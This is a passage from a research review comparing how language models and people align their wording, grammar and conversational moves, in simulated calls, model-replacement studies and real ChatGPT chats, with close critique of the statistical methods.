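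Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, tested the procedure with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B. Each character in a scene had a private goal, such as selling a chair for $100 or buying it for $80. In one version, a single model knew both goals and wrote the whole scene. In the other, two copies of the model took turns, each playing one character and knowing only that character's goal. Human raters found the scenes written by one model much more natural, and the copies that took turns were wordier. When the copies could see each other's goals, the dialogue still seemed about as unnatural, so hidden information probably wasn't the cause.

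These results suggest that Vicuna and Wayfarer wrote shorter, more human-looking turns partly because they wrote each call in one go. But writing both parts also made the characters more agreeable, which can make the outcome of a call less natural. In bargaining scenes, the characters reached a deal 94% of the time when a single model wrote both parts, compared with 30% when copies of the model took turns.

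Writing turn by turn doesn't solve the other problem, that one model writes both speakers. Two turns by the same author will resemble each other whether or not the second responds to the first. A baseline pairing unrelated speakers would show how much of the similarity arises this way, but Mayor and colleagues don't report one.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, built such a baseline for GPT-5. They used a game in which two players see the same board of 20 abstract shapes, and one describes a shape so that the other can find it. Human players might begin with "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" and later say "the dinosaur", because they have settled on a name. The researchers compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 human pairs. They also created fake pairs by combining descriptions of the same shape from similar points in different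 games.

People in real pairs shared more of their labels than people in fake pairs, and the gap grew over the game. The GPT-5 agents' labels overlapped almost completely, but equally so in real and fake pairs. The agents seem to have used the same words because they were the same model looking at the same shape. They also didn't shorten their descriptions, and used about 129 words per round, compared with 21 for people. A telephone call leaves much more room for variety than a picture game, so the effect in Mayor's calls may be smaller.

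### GPT-4o agents adapting to each other

Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, included unrelated partners. They gave GPT-4o 17 personas, with instructions to sound "poetic and evocative", for example, or "hesitant and unsure", and had every persona talk to every other about what makes a day a good day. The lengths of the turns and conversations closely matched those of the human calls in Switchboard.

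To measure adaptation, they used Reitter and Moore's test for long-term repetition, again with unrelated conversations as the control. For each grammar rule a speaker used in the second half of a conversation, they checked whether the other speaker had used it in the first half, so speakers repeating themselves did not count. Their regression controlled for how common each rule was and how many different rules the other speaker had used.

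GPT-4o did adapt. The coefficient for being in the same conversation was 0.198, compared with 0.228 for people in 650 Switchboard calls analysed with the same method. So for GPT-4o, the odds of finding a rule of average frequency in the first half were about 22% higher with the real partner than with a stranger, and for people they were about 26% higher. GPT-4o's estimate is uncertain, and the true effect could be somewhat larger or smaller than the human one, but there is no sign of over-alignment.

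This fits the suspicion that long turns inflated the grammar scores in Mayor's calls, as does Eberstadt's finding that replies with more grammatical material overlap more with the previous turn. But the studies aren't directly comparable, because Mayor and colleagues tested other models and compared neighbouring turns, while Kandra and colleagues looked for effects over a whole conversation.

Kandra and colleagues also left out 12 of their 136 conversations because these ended in repeating patterns. The two agents may well have sounded more alike in those 12 than in any of the others, so the omission could hide some over-alignment.

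In a second analysis, the researchers generated 520 conversations between the same two personas, one "smooth and reassuring" and the other "analytical and precise", and kept 506. They compared how often each agent used each grammar rule in successive stretches of 200 words. The two agents became steadily more similar, most quickly at the start. However, both were GPT-4o, so they would also have become more similar if each had slowly dropped its persona and returned to the model's usual style. The analysis did not include a comparison with unrelated partners, which could have ruled this out.

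Agents can also copy each other's roles. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between a customer agent and a seller agent. In 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting, the customer agent began to talk like the seller, for instance by proposing a package that a hotel would offer. This usually began after seven or more turns. GPT-5 had some of the lowest rates, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had consistently high ones. Many of the pairs combined different models, so similarity between two copies of the same model can't be the only cause.

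*SPASM* (2026) proposes a feedback loop as the cause. Each agent's text becomes part of the other's input, so when one slips out of its role, the other becomes more likely to slip in the same way. This hypothesis would also explain why some of Kandra's conversations ended in repeating patterns. A human partner could break the loop by objecting or changing the subject.

Results from pairs of agents may not carry over to chats with users. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the complexity of speakers' sentences in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, using measures such as how deeply the grammar was nested. People tended to converge in complexity over a conversation, but in chats between users and models, none of the four individual measures showed significant convergence.

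### The same openings, again and again

The openings of the calls give clearer evidence of low diversity. In real calls, people asked "how are you?" less than 30% of the time and said "nice to meet you" 23% of the time. The models asked "how are you?" in almost every call. When the researchers asked for a fuller opening, the models also wrote "nice to meet you" in more than 80% of calls. Callers never asked where the other person was from in the GPT4-1 calls, but they almost always did in the calls from GPT4-2, Wayfarer and both Claude collections.

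The instructions partly explain this, since the researchers had asked for such questions in every collection except GPT4-1. But the result still shows how hard it is to make invented calls as varied as real ones. Each of these openings would be unremarkable by itself, so the problem appears only across repeated samples, where a feature found in almost none of the calls appeared in almost all of them once the researchers asked for it.

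The models also underused, and sometimes misplaced, the small words people use to coordinate a conversation. In real calls, "uh-huh" occurred about once per 100 words, usually as a whole turn that let the other person carry on. Four of the six model collections contained almost none. In the other two, "uh-huh" was rare and often came at the start of a full turn, where it doesn't let the other person carry on. "Okay" appeared in 94% of human openings, where it often marks the move to the main topic, but in almost no model-written ones.

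The gap between Claude-2 and people in the use of "oh" is much larger per turn than per word. Per 100 words, Claude-2 used it only slightly more than people did. But Claude-2's turns were more than five times as long, and 77% of them began with "oh", while the human rate works out at about 8 uses per 100 turns. A listener would notice this difference at once.

Many of the model-written calls also ended with the two strangers making an actual appointment to talk again or to meet, whereas real callers often say something like "talk to you soon" without meaning it.

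### Whether readers can tell

Mayor and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the model-written calls. Each of 340 participants read one excerpt of at least 400 words and guessed whether people or bots had produced it, with a £1 bonus for a correct answer. Participants judged real excerpts human 64% of the time and model-written ones 29%. The difference is clear (p < 0.001), although 64% is not reliably better than guessing, since it comes from only 50 judgments of five calls.

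Another 741 people judged snippets of four turns and did much worse. They called 44% of the real snippets human and 38% of the model-written ones, which is not a significant difference. They attributed most of the real openings to bots. Longer excerpts may be easier to judge because stock phrases and repeated turn formats only become obvious over several turns.

Vicuna and Wayfarer had the most human-like alignment scores, but participants judged long excerpts from their calls human only 18% and 16% of the time. They judged excerpts from Claude-1, which had some of the highest alignment scores and the longest turns, human 48% of the time. Each collection had so few calls that this ranking could easily change. Claude-1 may also have had an advantage, because 400 words from the main part of one of its calls cover only about five turns, which gives participants little chance to notice a pattern.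 Even so, a normal alignment score clearly isn't enough to make a conversation seem human.

### Chinese family calls

Tantucci and Sparvoli (2025), in *AI, be less ‘stereotypical’*, compared real calls in Chinese with calls written by ChatGPT. They took 240 turns from each of five calls between parents and their adult children abroad, uploaded them to ChatGPT with each speaker's gender and age group, and asked for an alternative set of conversations with the same number of rows. They don't say which version of ChatGPT they used.

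One measure is resonance, the reuse of a partner's construction. A daughter says that "everyone does their own", and her mother answers, "Every person does something like this." In Chinese, the two sentences share a six-part frame, so the reply scores 6 for resonance. The mother changed one part, so the reply also scores 1 for creativity.

Tantucci and Sparvoli's regressions don't establish their claim that ChatGPT's resonance was higher than people's. The intercept is the predicted resonance of a turn with no creative changes and none of the other features in the regression, such as words that acknowledge what the partner said. It was 0.36 for ChatGPT and 1.48 for people, and each creative change adds 1.90 for ChatGPT and 1.36 for people. By these figures, ChatGPT's resonance would be lower than people's in turns with up to two creative changes and higher in turns with three or more. Which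 was higher overall depends on how common such turns were, and Tantucci and Sparvoli don't report the averages.

They also take the narrower error margins in the ChatGPT regression as a sign that its conversations were all alike. But a more direct estimate in the regressions, of how much resonance varied between conversations, was similar for ChatGPT (0.11) and people (0.14). Neither figure is precise, because each is based on only five conversations.

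The evidence on vocabulary and advice is more convincing. The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, was around 0.20 for ChatGPT and 0.26 for people. The two also used different kinds of directives, which are utterances that try to get the listener to do something. Recommendations made up 65% of ChatGPT's directives but only 11% of the human ones. Requests were the most common kind in the real calls, at 36%, compared with 4% for ChatGPT.

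The real families also argued about their requests. In one call, a mother tells her daughter to write someone a letter, and the daughter laughs and says she doesn't have time. Her father points out that it would take ten minutes. The daughter still won't do it, and her mother gives in and says it can wait until the holidays. In one of ChatGPT's calls, a father says "You should relax more", and his daughter replies that she understands and will try to relax more, which almost any dutiful daughter could have said. The real calls contained three refusals and six requests for clarification, while ChatGPT's contained neither.

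The samples are small and unequal. The count of directives covers 1,200 human utterances but only 255 from ChatGPT, although the researchers had asked for equal numbers. All the real calls came from five families, and one family could have been unusually argumentative. But the difference in sample size probably doesn't explain ChatGPT's smaller vocabulary, because a shorter text normally has a higher type-token ratio.

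ChatGPT had also seen the real calls, so any resonance in its versions could be imitated from the transcripts. The study therefore can't show how much resonance ChatGPT would produce without them. The narrow range of directives is more striking for the same reason. Although the transcripts included refusals and haggling, ChatGPT still wrote parents who give sensible advice and children who take it.

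### Later models

The models that wrote these calls are all old now. Lucas Bietti, one of Mayor's co-authors, predicted in Norwegian SciTech News' *Why ChatGPT is bad at imitating people* (2025) that better models would narrow the gap with human conversation but that key differences would probably remain.

Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 on 300 passages from real meetings and debates. Each model received 30 turns of a conversation and a summary of what came before, then wrote the next 30 turns for all the speakers. The researchers compared these turns with the real ones, a closer match than Mayor's separate collections. They used another model, o4-mini, to count ten kinds of awkward behaviour, including interruptions, misunderstandings, evasive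 answers and refusals to accept a consensus.

The models produced far less of this behaviour than people did. When the researchers listed the ten kinds and told the models to include them about as often as in the earlier turns, the models overused them, much as GPT-4 and Claude had overused "nice to meet you". Training on real conversations led to a different problem, too much repetition and redundancy.

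The evidence that models write too few interruptions is much firmer than the evidence that they write too few misunderstandings. When five people labelled a sample of the conversations, their counts of interruptions agreed well (an average correlation of 0.73), but their counts of misunderstandings did not agree at all (0.001).

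## Model replies set against the human reply in the same place

Models wrote every speaker's lines in the invented telephone calls and meetings. Blevins and colleagues replaced one speaker in existing dialogues, so they could compare each model reply with what a person had said at that point. Models usually repeated more of the previous turn's words than the person did, but chat-tuned models did so less than pretrained ones. When Eberstadt measured grammar in some of the same replies, chat-tuned models seemed to align more than pretrained ones. Most of this apparent conflict comes from how the two measures treat long replies.

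### Swapping in a model at turn six

Blevins and colleagues illustrate the design with two friends discussing last night's game. The second friend admits to nearly switching it off early, and the first says "That would've been a big mistake." In the original conversation, the second friend answers "Definitely. Best game of the season so far." The model is given the same five turns and replies "No kidding. I almost missed the best part!" The researchers score both replies against the first friend's last turn. They also score a random line from another conversation against it, such as "I think I left my jacket there."

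The model also writes turns eight, ten and so on, but the first speaker's lines stay the same, so later exchanges can stop making sense. In one of the collections, 1,211 of the 1,918 replaced turns came after an earlier model reply. However, Blevins and colleagues also analysed turn six alone in that collection and found the same difference between pretrained and chat-tuned models.

Earlier studies used similar designs. In *Attribution and Alignment*, three older models (GPT-2, OPT and DialoGPT) wrote the tenth turn of excerpts from Switchboard and the Map Task. After further training on such transcripts, they reproduced some human patterns of repetition, but not consistently across models or collections.

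Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared conversational moves instead of wording. They had GPT-3.5 reply in place of a teacher, a persuader or someone offering emotional support. In the support chats, human supporters asked a follow-up question in 28% of their messages, compared with 11% for GPT-3.5. Messages that only acknowledged what the other person had said made up 13% of the human supporters' messages and 1% of GPT-3.5's.

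Shaikh and colleagues also measured how well people agreed with each other on where to make these moves in the support chats. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people agreed with each other at about 0.38, while GPT-3.5 agreed with the original supporters at 0.12 or less. Such comparisons need many positions because even people agree only modestly.

Blevins and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3, each in four sizes. The smallest had 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and the largest had 70 billion. They used the pretrained and chat-tuned versions of each, which makes sixteen models. The dialogues came from three collections:

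- **DailyDialog:** 707 short everyday conversations from websites for people learning English
- **Film scripts:** 1,000 conversations between characters
- **Radio interviews:** 1,000 interviews from the American network NPR

None of these is casual, spontaneous talk, so the human replies may not show how much people normally repeat. A screenwriter might cut a repeated word that a speaker would leave in, and someone writing a dialogue for learners might repeat a phrase to teach it.

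The researchers also stopped each model reply at 40 tokens (words or word pieces), or about 30 words. This is enough for DailyDialog, where turns average 13 words, but not for the interviews, where they average 48.

The models were also role-playing. In one example, the speaker labelled "assistant" is a hotel guest ordering breakfast. A chat-tuned model may well repeat a different amount when it speaks as a guest than when it answers its own user.

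### Repeated words

The table shows the share of a reply's distinct words that also appear in the previous turn, calculated from the scores for new words. Each range covers eight models.

| Who wrote the reply | DailyDialog | Film scripts | Radio interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original speaker | 24% | 24% | 41% |
| A random person from the same collection | 21% | 21% | 41% |
| Pretrained models | 31–34% | 32–36% | 48–56% |
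| Chat-tuned models | 24–30% | 27–33% | 32–43% |

Sixteen models and three collections make 48 settings. In 38 of them (79.2%), the model repeated significantly more than the person. Those 38 include all 24 settings with a pretrained model, but only 14 of the 24 with a chat-tuned one. In DailyDialog, the three larger chat-tuned Gemma models repeated about as much as people. In the interviews, seven of the eight chat-tuned models repeated less than people.

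The chat-tuned version also repeated a smaller share of words than its pretrained counterpart in all 24 possible comparisons. Blevins and colleagues suggest that chat training encourages models to introduce new information, whereas pretraining teaches them to fit the text they are given.

People repeated only slightly more than a random reply would have, and in the interviews hardly more at all. Pretrained models repeated more than people did by 6 to 14 percentage points, which in each collection was more than twice the gap between people and the random replies. Some of the models' extra repetition might come from preferring common words, and comparing with random replies can't rule this out.

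### Names, function words and turn length

Names show the opposite pattern. The DailyDialog scores work out to 28 names repeated from the previous turn across all 1,918 human replies, compared with 39 for pretrained Gemma 27B and 129 for its chat-tuned version. All eight chat-tuned models repeated significantly more names than people did in both DailyDialog and the film scripts, while pretrained models mostly stayed close to the human figure. Overall, models repeated more names than people in 35.4% of the 48 settings.

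This measure counts repeated names per reply without adjusting for length, so a longer reply has more chances to repeat one. The result changed in the interviews, where at least 13 of the 16 models repeated fewer names than people, perhaps because people could talk at length but models had to stop at 40 tokens. Length probably doesn't fully explain the DailyDialog result, though. Chat-tuned Gemma 27B repeated over four times as many names as people there, and to do that at the same rate per word, its replies would have had to be several times longer than theirs.

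For function words, pretrained models scored about 0.03 to 0.06 higher than people in DailyDialog and the film scripts, with little difference in the interviews. These gaps are weak evidence of adaptation because turn length alone could explain them. *Coordinating Chaos* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2025) cites a test in which this kind of score varied by up to 0.15 with turn length, even when the true level of matching was about the same.

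Leaving words out can also raise the score. When a customer in a flower shop says "I will take ten", the human florist asks "Do you want to add some baby's breath for that?" The largest pretrained Llama asks "Do you want them delivered?" Neither the customer nor the model uses a quantifier, so they match perfectly on that measure, while the florist loses points for "some".

Blevins and colleagues checked whether this model was responding to quantifiers in the previous turn. It used fewer quantifiers than the person did about as often when that turn contained one (28.6%) as when it didn't (24.1%). So its high score seems to come partly from rarely using quantifiers.

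Chat-tuned Gemma 27B had the opposite problem with conjunctions. After a shop assistant points out the shelf of medicines, the pretrained version generates "Thank you," while the chat-tuned version generates "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" The "and" is a natural way to continue, but it counts as a mismatch because the shop assistant had used no conjunctions.

Blevins and colleagues report that models matched the length of the previous turn more closely than people did in 62.5% of settings. This figure may be unreliable, because the published interview scores for all sixteen models are identical to the film script scores to five decimal places. This is probably a copying error, and the true interview scores could be quite different. In DailyDialog, which the duplication doesn't affect, only two models were clearly closer to the previous turn's length than people (p < 0.001), and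 five were clearly further away.

### Overlap in grammar

Eberstadt analysed the DailyDialog replies, excluding 17 positions where no grammar rule in the previous turn met the inclusion criteria. This left 1,901 positions for each model.

Pretrained models used 14% to 17% of the previous turn's rules, while chat-tuned models used 19% to 26%. The chat-tuned version used a larger share in all eight pairs.

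Eberstadt then used a logistic regression to compare each model with people. A coefficient of 0 means the model's reply and the person's were equally likely to reuse a rule from the previous turn. For chat-tuned models, the coefficients ranged from 0.398 to 0.796, so the odds of reuse were about 1.5 to 2.2 times as high as for people. For pretrained models, they ranged from −0.030 to 0.240, and only four of the eight were significantly above 0.

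The chat-tuned replies contained more grammar that would match any turn, so these figures don't by themselves show that chat tuning causes over-alignment in grammar. When Eberstadt paired the replies with unrelated turns, the odds of finding one of the turn's grammar rules in the reply were about twice as high for chat-tuned models as for pretrained ones. Pairing the replies with the real turns multiplied those odds by about 3.2 for pretrained models and 2.4 for chat-tuned ones. This suggests that both kinds of model fitted their grammar to the real turn, but that the pretrained models did so more.

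Eberstadt did not pair the human replies with unrelated turns, so the analysis can't show whether models respond to their partner's grammar more than people do.

### Longer replies overlap more

A reply can share more grammar with the previous turn simply because it contains more grammar. Suppose someone's turn uses ten different rules, and three replies use some of them again:

| Reply | Different rules in the reply | Rules shared with the previous turn | Share of the previous turn's rules | Share of the reply's own rules |
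|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 | 2 | 20% | 33% |
| Pretrained model | 4 | 2 | 20% | 50% |
| Chat-tuned model | 12 | 4 | 40% | 33% |

The chat-tuned model's reply has twice as much overlap as the person's, but it also contains twice as many rules, so its rate of copying is no higher. The pretrained model's reply has the same total overlap as the person's but is shorter, so it has a higher rate of copying.

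Eberstadt calls the first quantity total overlap and the second conditional reuse, meaning the tendency to reuse grammar rules when replies contain the same number of different rules. For pretrained models, doubling that number roughly quadrupled the odds that a reply would contain a given rule from the previous turn.

When Eberstadt held this number constant, the order reversed. Pretrained models exceeded people by 0.683 to 0.922, so their odds of reuse were about 2.0 to 2.5 times as high. Five chat-tuned models exceeded people by much less, 0.166 to 0.525, or about 1.2 to 1.7 times the odds. The other three chat-tuned models, Gemma 4B, 12B and 27B, did not differ detectably from people.

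An earlier version of the paper was titled *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Reuse Human Syntax More Than Humans Do*. According to the new title, these models produce more overlap than humans but not more conditional reuse. This slightly overcorrects, since five of the eight models did show more conditional reuse than humans. The analysis does firmly support the claim that the instruction-tuned models showed less conditional reuse than pretrained models.

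Eberstadt repeated the comparison using only reply sizes that were common for both versions of a model, because the regression might otherwise compare replies of a size that one version hardly ever writes. The odds of reuse were still about 35% lower for the chat-tuned versions. But this check kept just a third of chat-tuned Gemma 27B's replies, so it provides little evidence about how that model normally writes.

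Research on people has produced a similar reversal. Earlier studies had found that people match the style of powerful partners, such as Supreme Court judges, more than they match the style of less powerful ones. In *Not that much power*, Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018) reproduced this effect and then added the length of the previous turn to their regression. The coefficient for power changed from 0.078 to −0.103 in the court data, and the effect disappeared among Wikipedia editors.

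Chat-tuned models' lead over pretrained ones in total overlap was greater for common rules than for rare ones. This also suggests an effect of length, because a longer reply is likely to contain common rules whatever the partner said. Overlap in rare rules is better evidence of a response to the partner, and for all sixteen models the real turn made more difference to rare rules than to common ones. Shared topic may explain part of that difference.

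### What chat tuning changes

The effect of chat tuning on alignment depends on the level of language:

- **Words:** Chat-tuned models repeated a smaller share of words than pretrained ones in every comparison that Blevins and colleagues made. Eberstadt used a cosine that gives rare words more weight and found no consistent difference, with four pairs going each way.
- **Names:** Chat-tuned models repeated more names than pretrained ones, at least in short everyday dialogues and film scripts. Their longer replies may explain part of this.
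- **Grammar:** Chat-tuned models had more total overlap but less conditional reuse.
- **Meaning:** All sixteen models stayed closer than people to the meaning of the previous turn. Chat-tuned models exceeded the human score by 0.053 to 0.104, compared with 0.018 to 0.037 for pretrained ones, and they were closer in all eight pairs.

The results for words depend on the measure. In DailyDialog, the three larger chat-tuned Gemma models repeated about the same share of words as people did, but their replies were significantly closer to the previous turn by cosine similarity. Extra sentences lower the share more than the cosine, and the cosine also gives more weight to unusual repeated words.

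Chat tuning increased alignment most consistently in meaning, but length could account for some of that too. A short reply such as "Thank you" can hardly resemble a question about medicines, whereas a longer reply will usually mention the subject. Eberstadt did not control for length here or compare the replies with unrelated turns. A model that stays on topic may also just be answering the question rather than adopting its partner's way of speaking.

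The claim that chat tuning causes over-alignment is partly right if it refers to what a user sees. Chat-tuned replies contain more of the user's grammar and names and stay closer to the user's topic. But pretrained models already have a stronger tendency than people to copy words and grammar, and chat tuning seems to weaken that tendency while making replies longer. None of these measures covers stance, so they don't show whether chat tuning makes models more agreeable.

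Neither study can show which stage of chat training is responsible, because each compares only the pretrained model with the finished one. Shaikh and colleagues separated the stages, but only for conversational moves. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, and saved ten versions during instruction tuning and ten during preference training. Instruction tuning had no clear effect on agreement between the model and people about when to ask or acknowledge. During preference training, agreement fell steadily for all three moves they studied (correlations of −0.70 to −0.89). Yet the finished model acknowledged its partner in 19% of messages, up from 12%, so it seems to have become worse at choosing when to do so. The same training might affect wording differently.

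The 40-token limit probably makes the difference in total overlap look smaller than it is in everyday use. Chat assistants often write several hundred words, which leaves far more room for a user's grammar and names to reappear. The share of repeated words could still fall in these longer replies, because most of the extra words would be new.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to larger models. Blevins and colleagues found no significant relation between size and alignment in any of 24 tests, but each test included only eight models, too few to detect a moderate trend. All sixteen models in the study are open models released in 2024 or 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

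## What happens in real chats between users and models

In the replacement studies, a model took over the part of a hotel guest or a radio host, and the other speaker couldn't react to it. In a real chat, the model speaks as an assistant, and the user can adapt to it. In studies of real chats, models score higher for alignment than their users. It is less clear how much of this is adaptation, because an assistant has to mention what the user asked about and usually writes far more than the user.

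Most of the evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. The newest ChatGPT model in these studies is GPT-4o, from 2024. No study appears to have measured alignment in real chats with a model released in 2026.

### ChatGPT and its users in eight languages

Blevins analysed WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Turkish and Chinese. There were up to 5,000 conversations per language, each with 2 to 10 exchanges. For comparison, Blevins used DailyDialog and a collection of chats in which people help each other with Ubuntu, a computer operating system. The table gives the directional scores for English.

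| Who is replying | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| ChatGPT's users | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| DailyDialog speakers | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People asking for Ubuntu help | 0.022 | 0.104 |
| People giving Ubuntu help | 0.020 | 0.103 |

When a user mentions one of the 100 listed nouns, ChatGPT's reply is on average 44 percentage points more likely than usual to contain it. ChatGPT's alignment scores were also higher than its users' in the other seven languages, two to three times as high for function words and three to four times as high for nouns. Blevins concludes that ChatGPT over-aligns, while people adapt to it about as much as they adapt to each other. However, the comparison with human conversation covers only English.

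The evidence of over-alignment in function words depends heavily on negation. ChatGPT scored 0.213 for negation and its users 0.081, while the scores in both human collections were close to 0. Without negation, ChatGPT's average falls to 0.050 and that of DailyDialog speakers rises to 0.041. Those speakers scored higher than ChatGPT for articles, conjunctions, prepositions and quantifiers. ChatGPT's long replies may have lowered its scores for such common words. The noun scores are therefore more striking than the function-word scores.

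### Naming what the user asked about

Some of the gap between ChatGPT and DailyDialog must come from the different roles of the speakers. Someone who asks ChatGPT why a function returns an empty list will probably get an answer containing "function" and "list", while a friend who is asked "How was your holiday?" can just say "It rained", which repeats none of the question's words.

The Ubuntu chats are a fairer comparison because the helpers also answer technical questions. Their noun score was no higher than that of the people they helped, so giving technical help doesn't by itself produce a score like ChatGPT's. But the helpers wrote much less, which left them little room to repeat anything. Blevins's totals work out to about 210 words or word pieces per turn in the English WildChat conversations, compared with 20 in the Ubuntu chats.

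The Ubuntu chats also cover one subject, while people ask ChatGPT about everything from code to fan fiction. This matters because Blevins pooled the conversations in each language. Suppose one chat in ten is about programming. In those chats, the word "code" appears in 80% of the model's long replies and 30% of the user's short messages, whatever the other side has just written. It never appears in the other chats. The directional scores for "code" would be:

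- **Model:** 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72
- **User:** 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27

The model scores nearly three times as high, although neither side responded to the other's wording. The ratio of the scores is just the ratio of 80% to 30%. The real noun scores also differ by a factor of about three, and this could happen in the same way if a typical noun appeared in three times as many replies as user messages. That is plausible because in the GPT-4o chats that Chen and colleagues studied, the median user message had 18 words or word pieces and the median reply had 271.

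ChatGPT may still repeat nouns more than a person would. Researchers could check this by comparing its replies with answers of similar length that people wrote to the same questions, for instance on technical forums.

The difference in length also tends to lower the users' scores, so they may adapt to ChatGPT more than the table suggests. Findings differ on whether people align more with human or artificial partners. According to *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), earlier experiments found that people aligned more with a partner they believed to be a computer, apparently because they thought computers were limited. But in a 2025 study of spoken dialogue, people aligned their grammar less with the same human partner when they believed that partner was artificial.

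### How similarity changes during a chat

Chen and colleagues applied their within-versus-between design to 1,319 English WildChat conversations with GPT-4o, each with at least five exchanges. They measured how much more similar GPT-4o's use of function words was to its own user's than to a stranger's. This gap was 0.171 in the first reply. Over the next ten replies, it averaged 0.068 and did not change detectably (p = 0.90).

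The users' gap was smaller, averaging 0.037, but it grew by about 0.004 per turn (p = 0.003), from roughly 0.02 to 0.055 over ten turns. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model adapts at once and then levels off, while users adapt gradually.

The drop after GPT-4o's first reply may not mean that it adapted less. An opening message often sets out a whole request, while a later one might be "make it shorter", which has too few function words to give a stable score. GPT-4o might also still be matching the style of the opening message, which would not be measured because the analysis compares each reply only with the message just before it.

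The growth on the users' side came from two of the ten word categories, second-person pronouns such as "you" and first-person singular pronouns such as "I". The effects over the ten turns were small (d = 0.22 and d = 0.14, where 0.2 is conventionally small). Compared with strangers, users moved about 0.7 words per 100 closer to GPT-4o's rate of "you" words and about 0.6 closer to its rate of "I" words.

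Chen and colleagues suggest that users gradually change how they present themselves. They point out that users said "I" less as the chats went on and so became more like GPT-4o, which rarely says "I". Callers in Switchboard also said "I" less over time, so the decline isn't specific to chats with a model. The decline also can't explain the result by itself, because the strangers in the comparison were GPT-4o too. A user who drifted towards GPT-4o's usual style would become more similar to its replies in every chat, so the gap between partners and strangers would stay the same.

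The cause must therefore be something that differs between chats. In a role-play, for example, both sides may increasingly write in the first person. Users may also paste parts of the model's replies back for revision, which would raise similarity without changing how they write. Similarity grew most clearly (0.008 per turn) in 626 chats that didn't fit the researchers' main topic categories, a mixed group that included role-play and translation. It didn't grow in the 465 coding chats.

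The evidence that users adapt over time is modest. Similarity rose in only 50.2% of chats, so the average increase reflects larger changes in some of them. Leaving out the first of the ten turns halves the estimated growth in similarity from 0.004 to 0.002, which is no longer significant (p = 0.19). In 499 chats with GPT-3.5, the estimate was again 0.004 but not significant (p = 0.109).

Switchboard callers, by contrast, became slightly less aligned as their calls went on. This may be because the calls were spoken and the chats were typed, not because the callers were talking to a person instead of a model. A collection of typed chats between people would be a better comparison.

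Blevins found no consistent change over time, even though both studies used WildChat. Of 32 trends for models and users across the eight languages, ten were significant, and some of these rose while others fell. In English, the function-word scores stayed flat for both ChatGPT and its users. Several differences between the studies could explain this:

- **What they tracked:** Blevins measured how strongly each turn affects the next, and a steady effect can still make two speakers more similar over time.
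- **How they counted:** Blevins recorded only whether a turn contained a pronoun, while Chen and colleagues measured pronouns as a share of all words. A user who went from five uses of "I" per message to one would change only the second measure.
- **Which words they combined:** Blevins tested the average of all the function-word categories for change over time, which could hide a small shift in pronouns.
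- **Which chats they used:** Blevins's English chats averaged 6 exchanges with older models, while the GPT-4o chats averaged about 18.

The two results are therefore compatible. Applying both measures to the same chats would show which of these differences matters most.

### Sentence complexity

Two people can use different words and constructions but still write equally complicated sentences. Wang and colleagues tested whether speakers become more alike in syntactic complexity. One of their four measures is the average distance between grammatically linked words. In "The book that Maria gave me fell", the linked words "book" and "fell" are five positions apart, while in "The book fell" they are next to each other. The other measures are the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree, the share of links that span more than three positions, and a score that combines depth with length.

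The researchers divided each conversation into eight phases. They counted a conversation as convergent if the speakers' complexity differed less in the last phase than in the first and the difference had shrunk at least twice along the way. They then shuffled the turns to see how often this would happen by chance. The chats with models, 7,850 in English and 234 in German, came from a public collection covering 25 models. The researchers did not analyze the models separately.

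Neither set of chats showed more convergence than chance on any of the four measures. Among the five collections of human conversations, convergence was clearest in German conversations where one person explained a board game to another, which showed it on all four measures. A set of Japanese conversations where one speaker steered the topic showed it on two.

The evidence from everyday human conversation is much weaker. Only one measure was significant in a second Japanese collection (p = 0.036), and none reached the usual 0.05 threshold in English video calls, although Wang and colleagues count one with p = 0.066. The Map Task showed no convergence. On the combined score, 39% of the video calls converged, compared with 48% after shuffling. For the English chats with models, the figures were 41% and 47%. On this measure, chatting with a model looks much like casual conversation between people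 and differs more from some of the conversations that had a set task or topic.

Wang and colleagues also looked for convergence across measures, such as one speaker's longer links going with the other's deeper trees. Here the pattern reversed, and both sets of chats with models converged, but only one of the five human collections did.

This result may partly reflect how short the chats were. The researchers' formula always gives a distance of zero for a phase in which each speaker has only one turn. If a chat has ten turns per speaker, some phases contain two turns from each speaker and others only one. If the two-turn phases come first, the distance will fall over the chat even if nobody adapts. Human conversations averaged more than 70 turns per speaker, so they would hardly be affected. When the researchers left out the shorter chats, the trend disappeared in German but remained in English.

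They also trained a classifier to tell the English chats with models from the video calls, using the rises and falls in complexity over each conversation. It was right 96% of the time, even after they balanced the two sets for length. But the calls were transcribed speech and the chats were typed, so the classifier could have learned to tell speech from typing. Its accuracy doesn't show that it could detect a model in a typed conversation, or that people and models converge differently.

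### Models writing the user's next message

In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had language models play the user. They gave a model the opening message of a WildChat conversation and ChatGPT's reply, and asked it to write the user's next message or predict that the user would stop. In one conversation, the real user asked for a probability involving blood pressure, then followed up with a related question. One model instead wrote a follow-up that began "As I sit here pondering the questions and calculations".

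The researchers first tested nine open models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi-3, Qwen2 and Command R families on 2,000 English conversations, using 46 prompts. For the 20 of their 21 measures that describe the text, they calculated the correlation between the models' messages and the users' real ones. A high correlation for length, for example, would mean the models wrote longer messages where the users did. The next message is hard for anyone to predict, so 12 of the researchers also did the task themselves.

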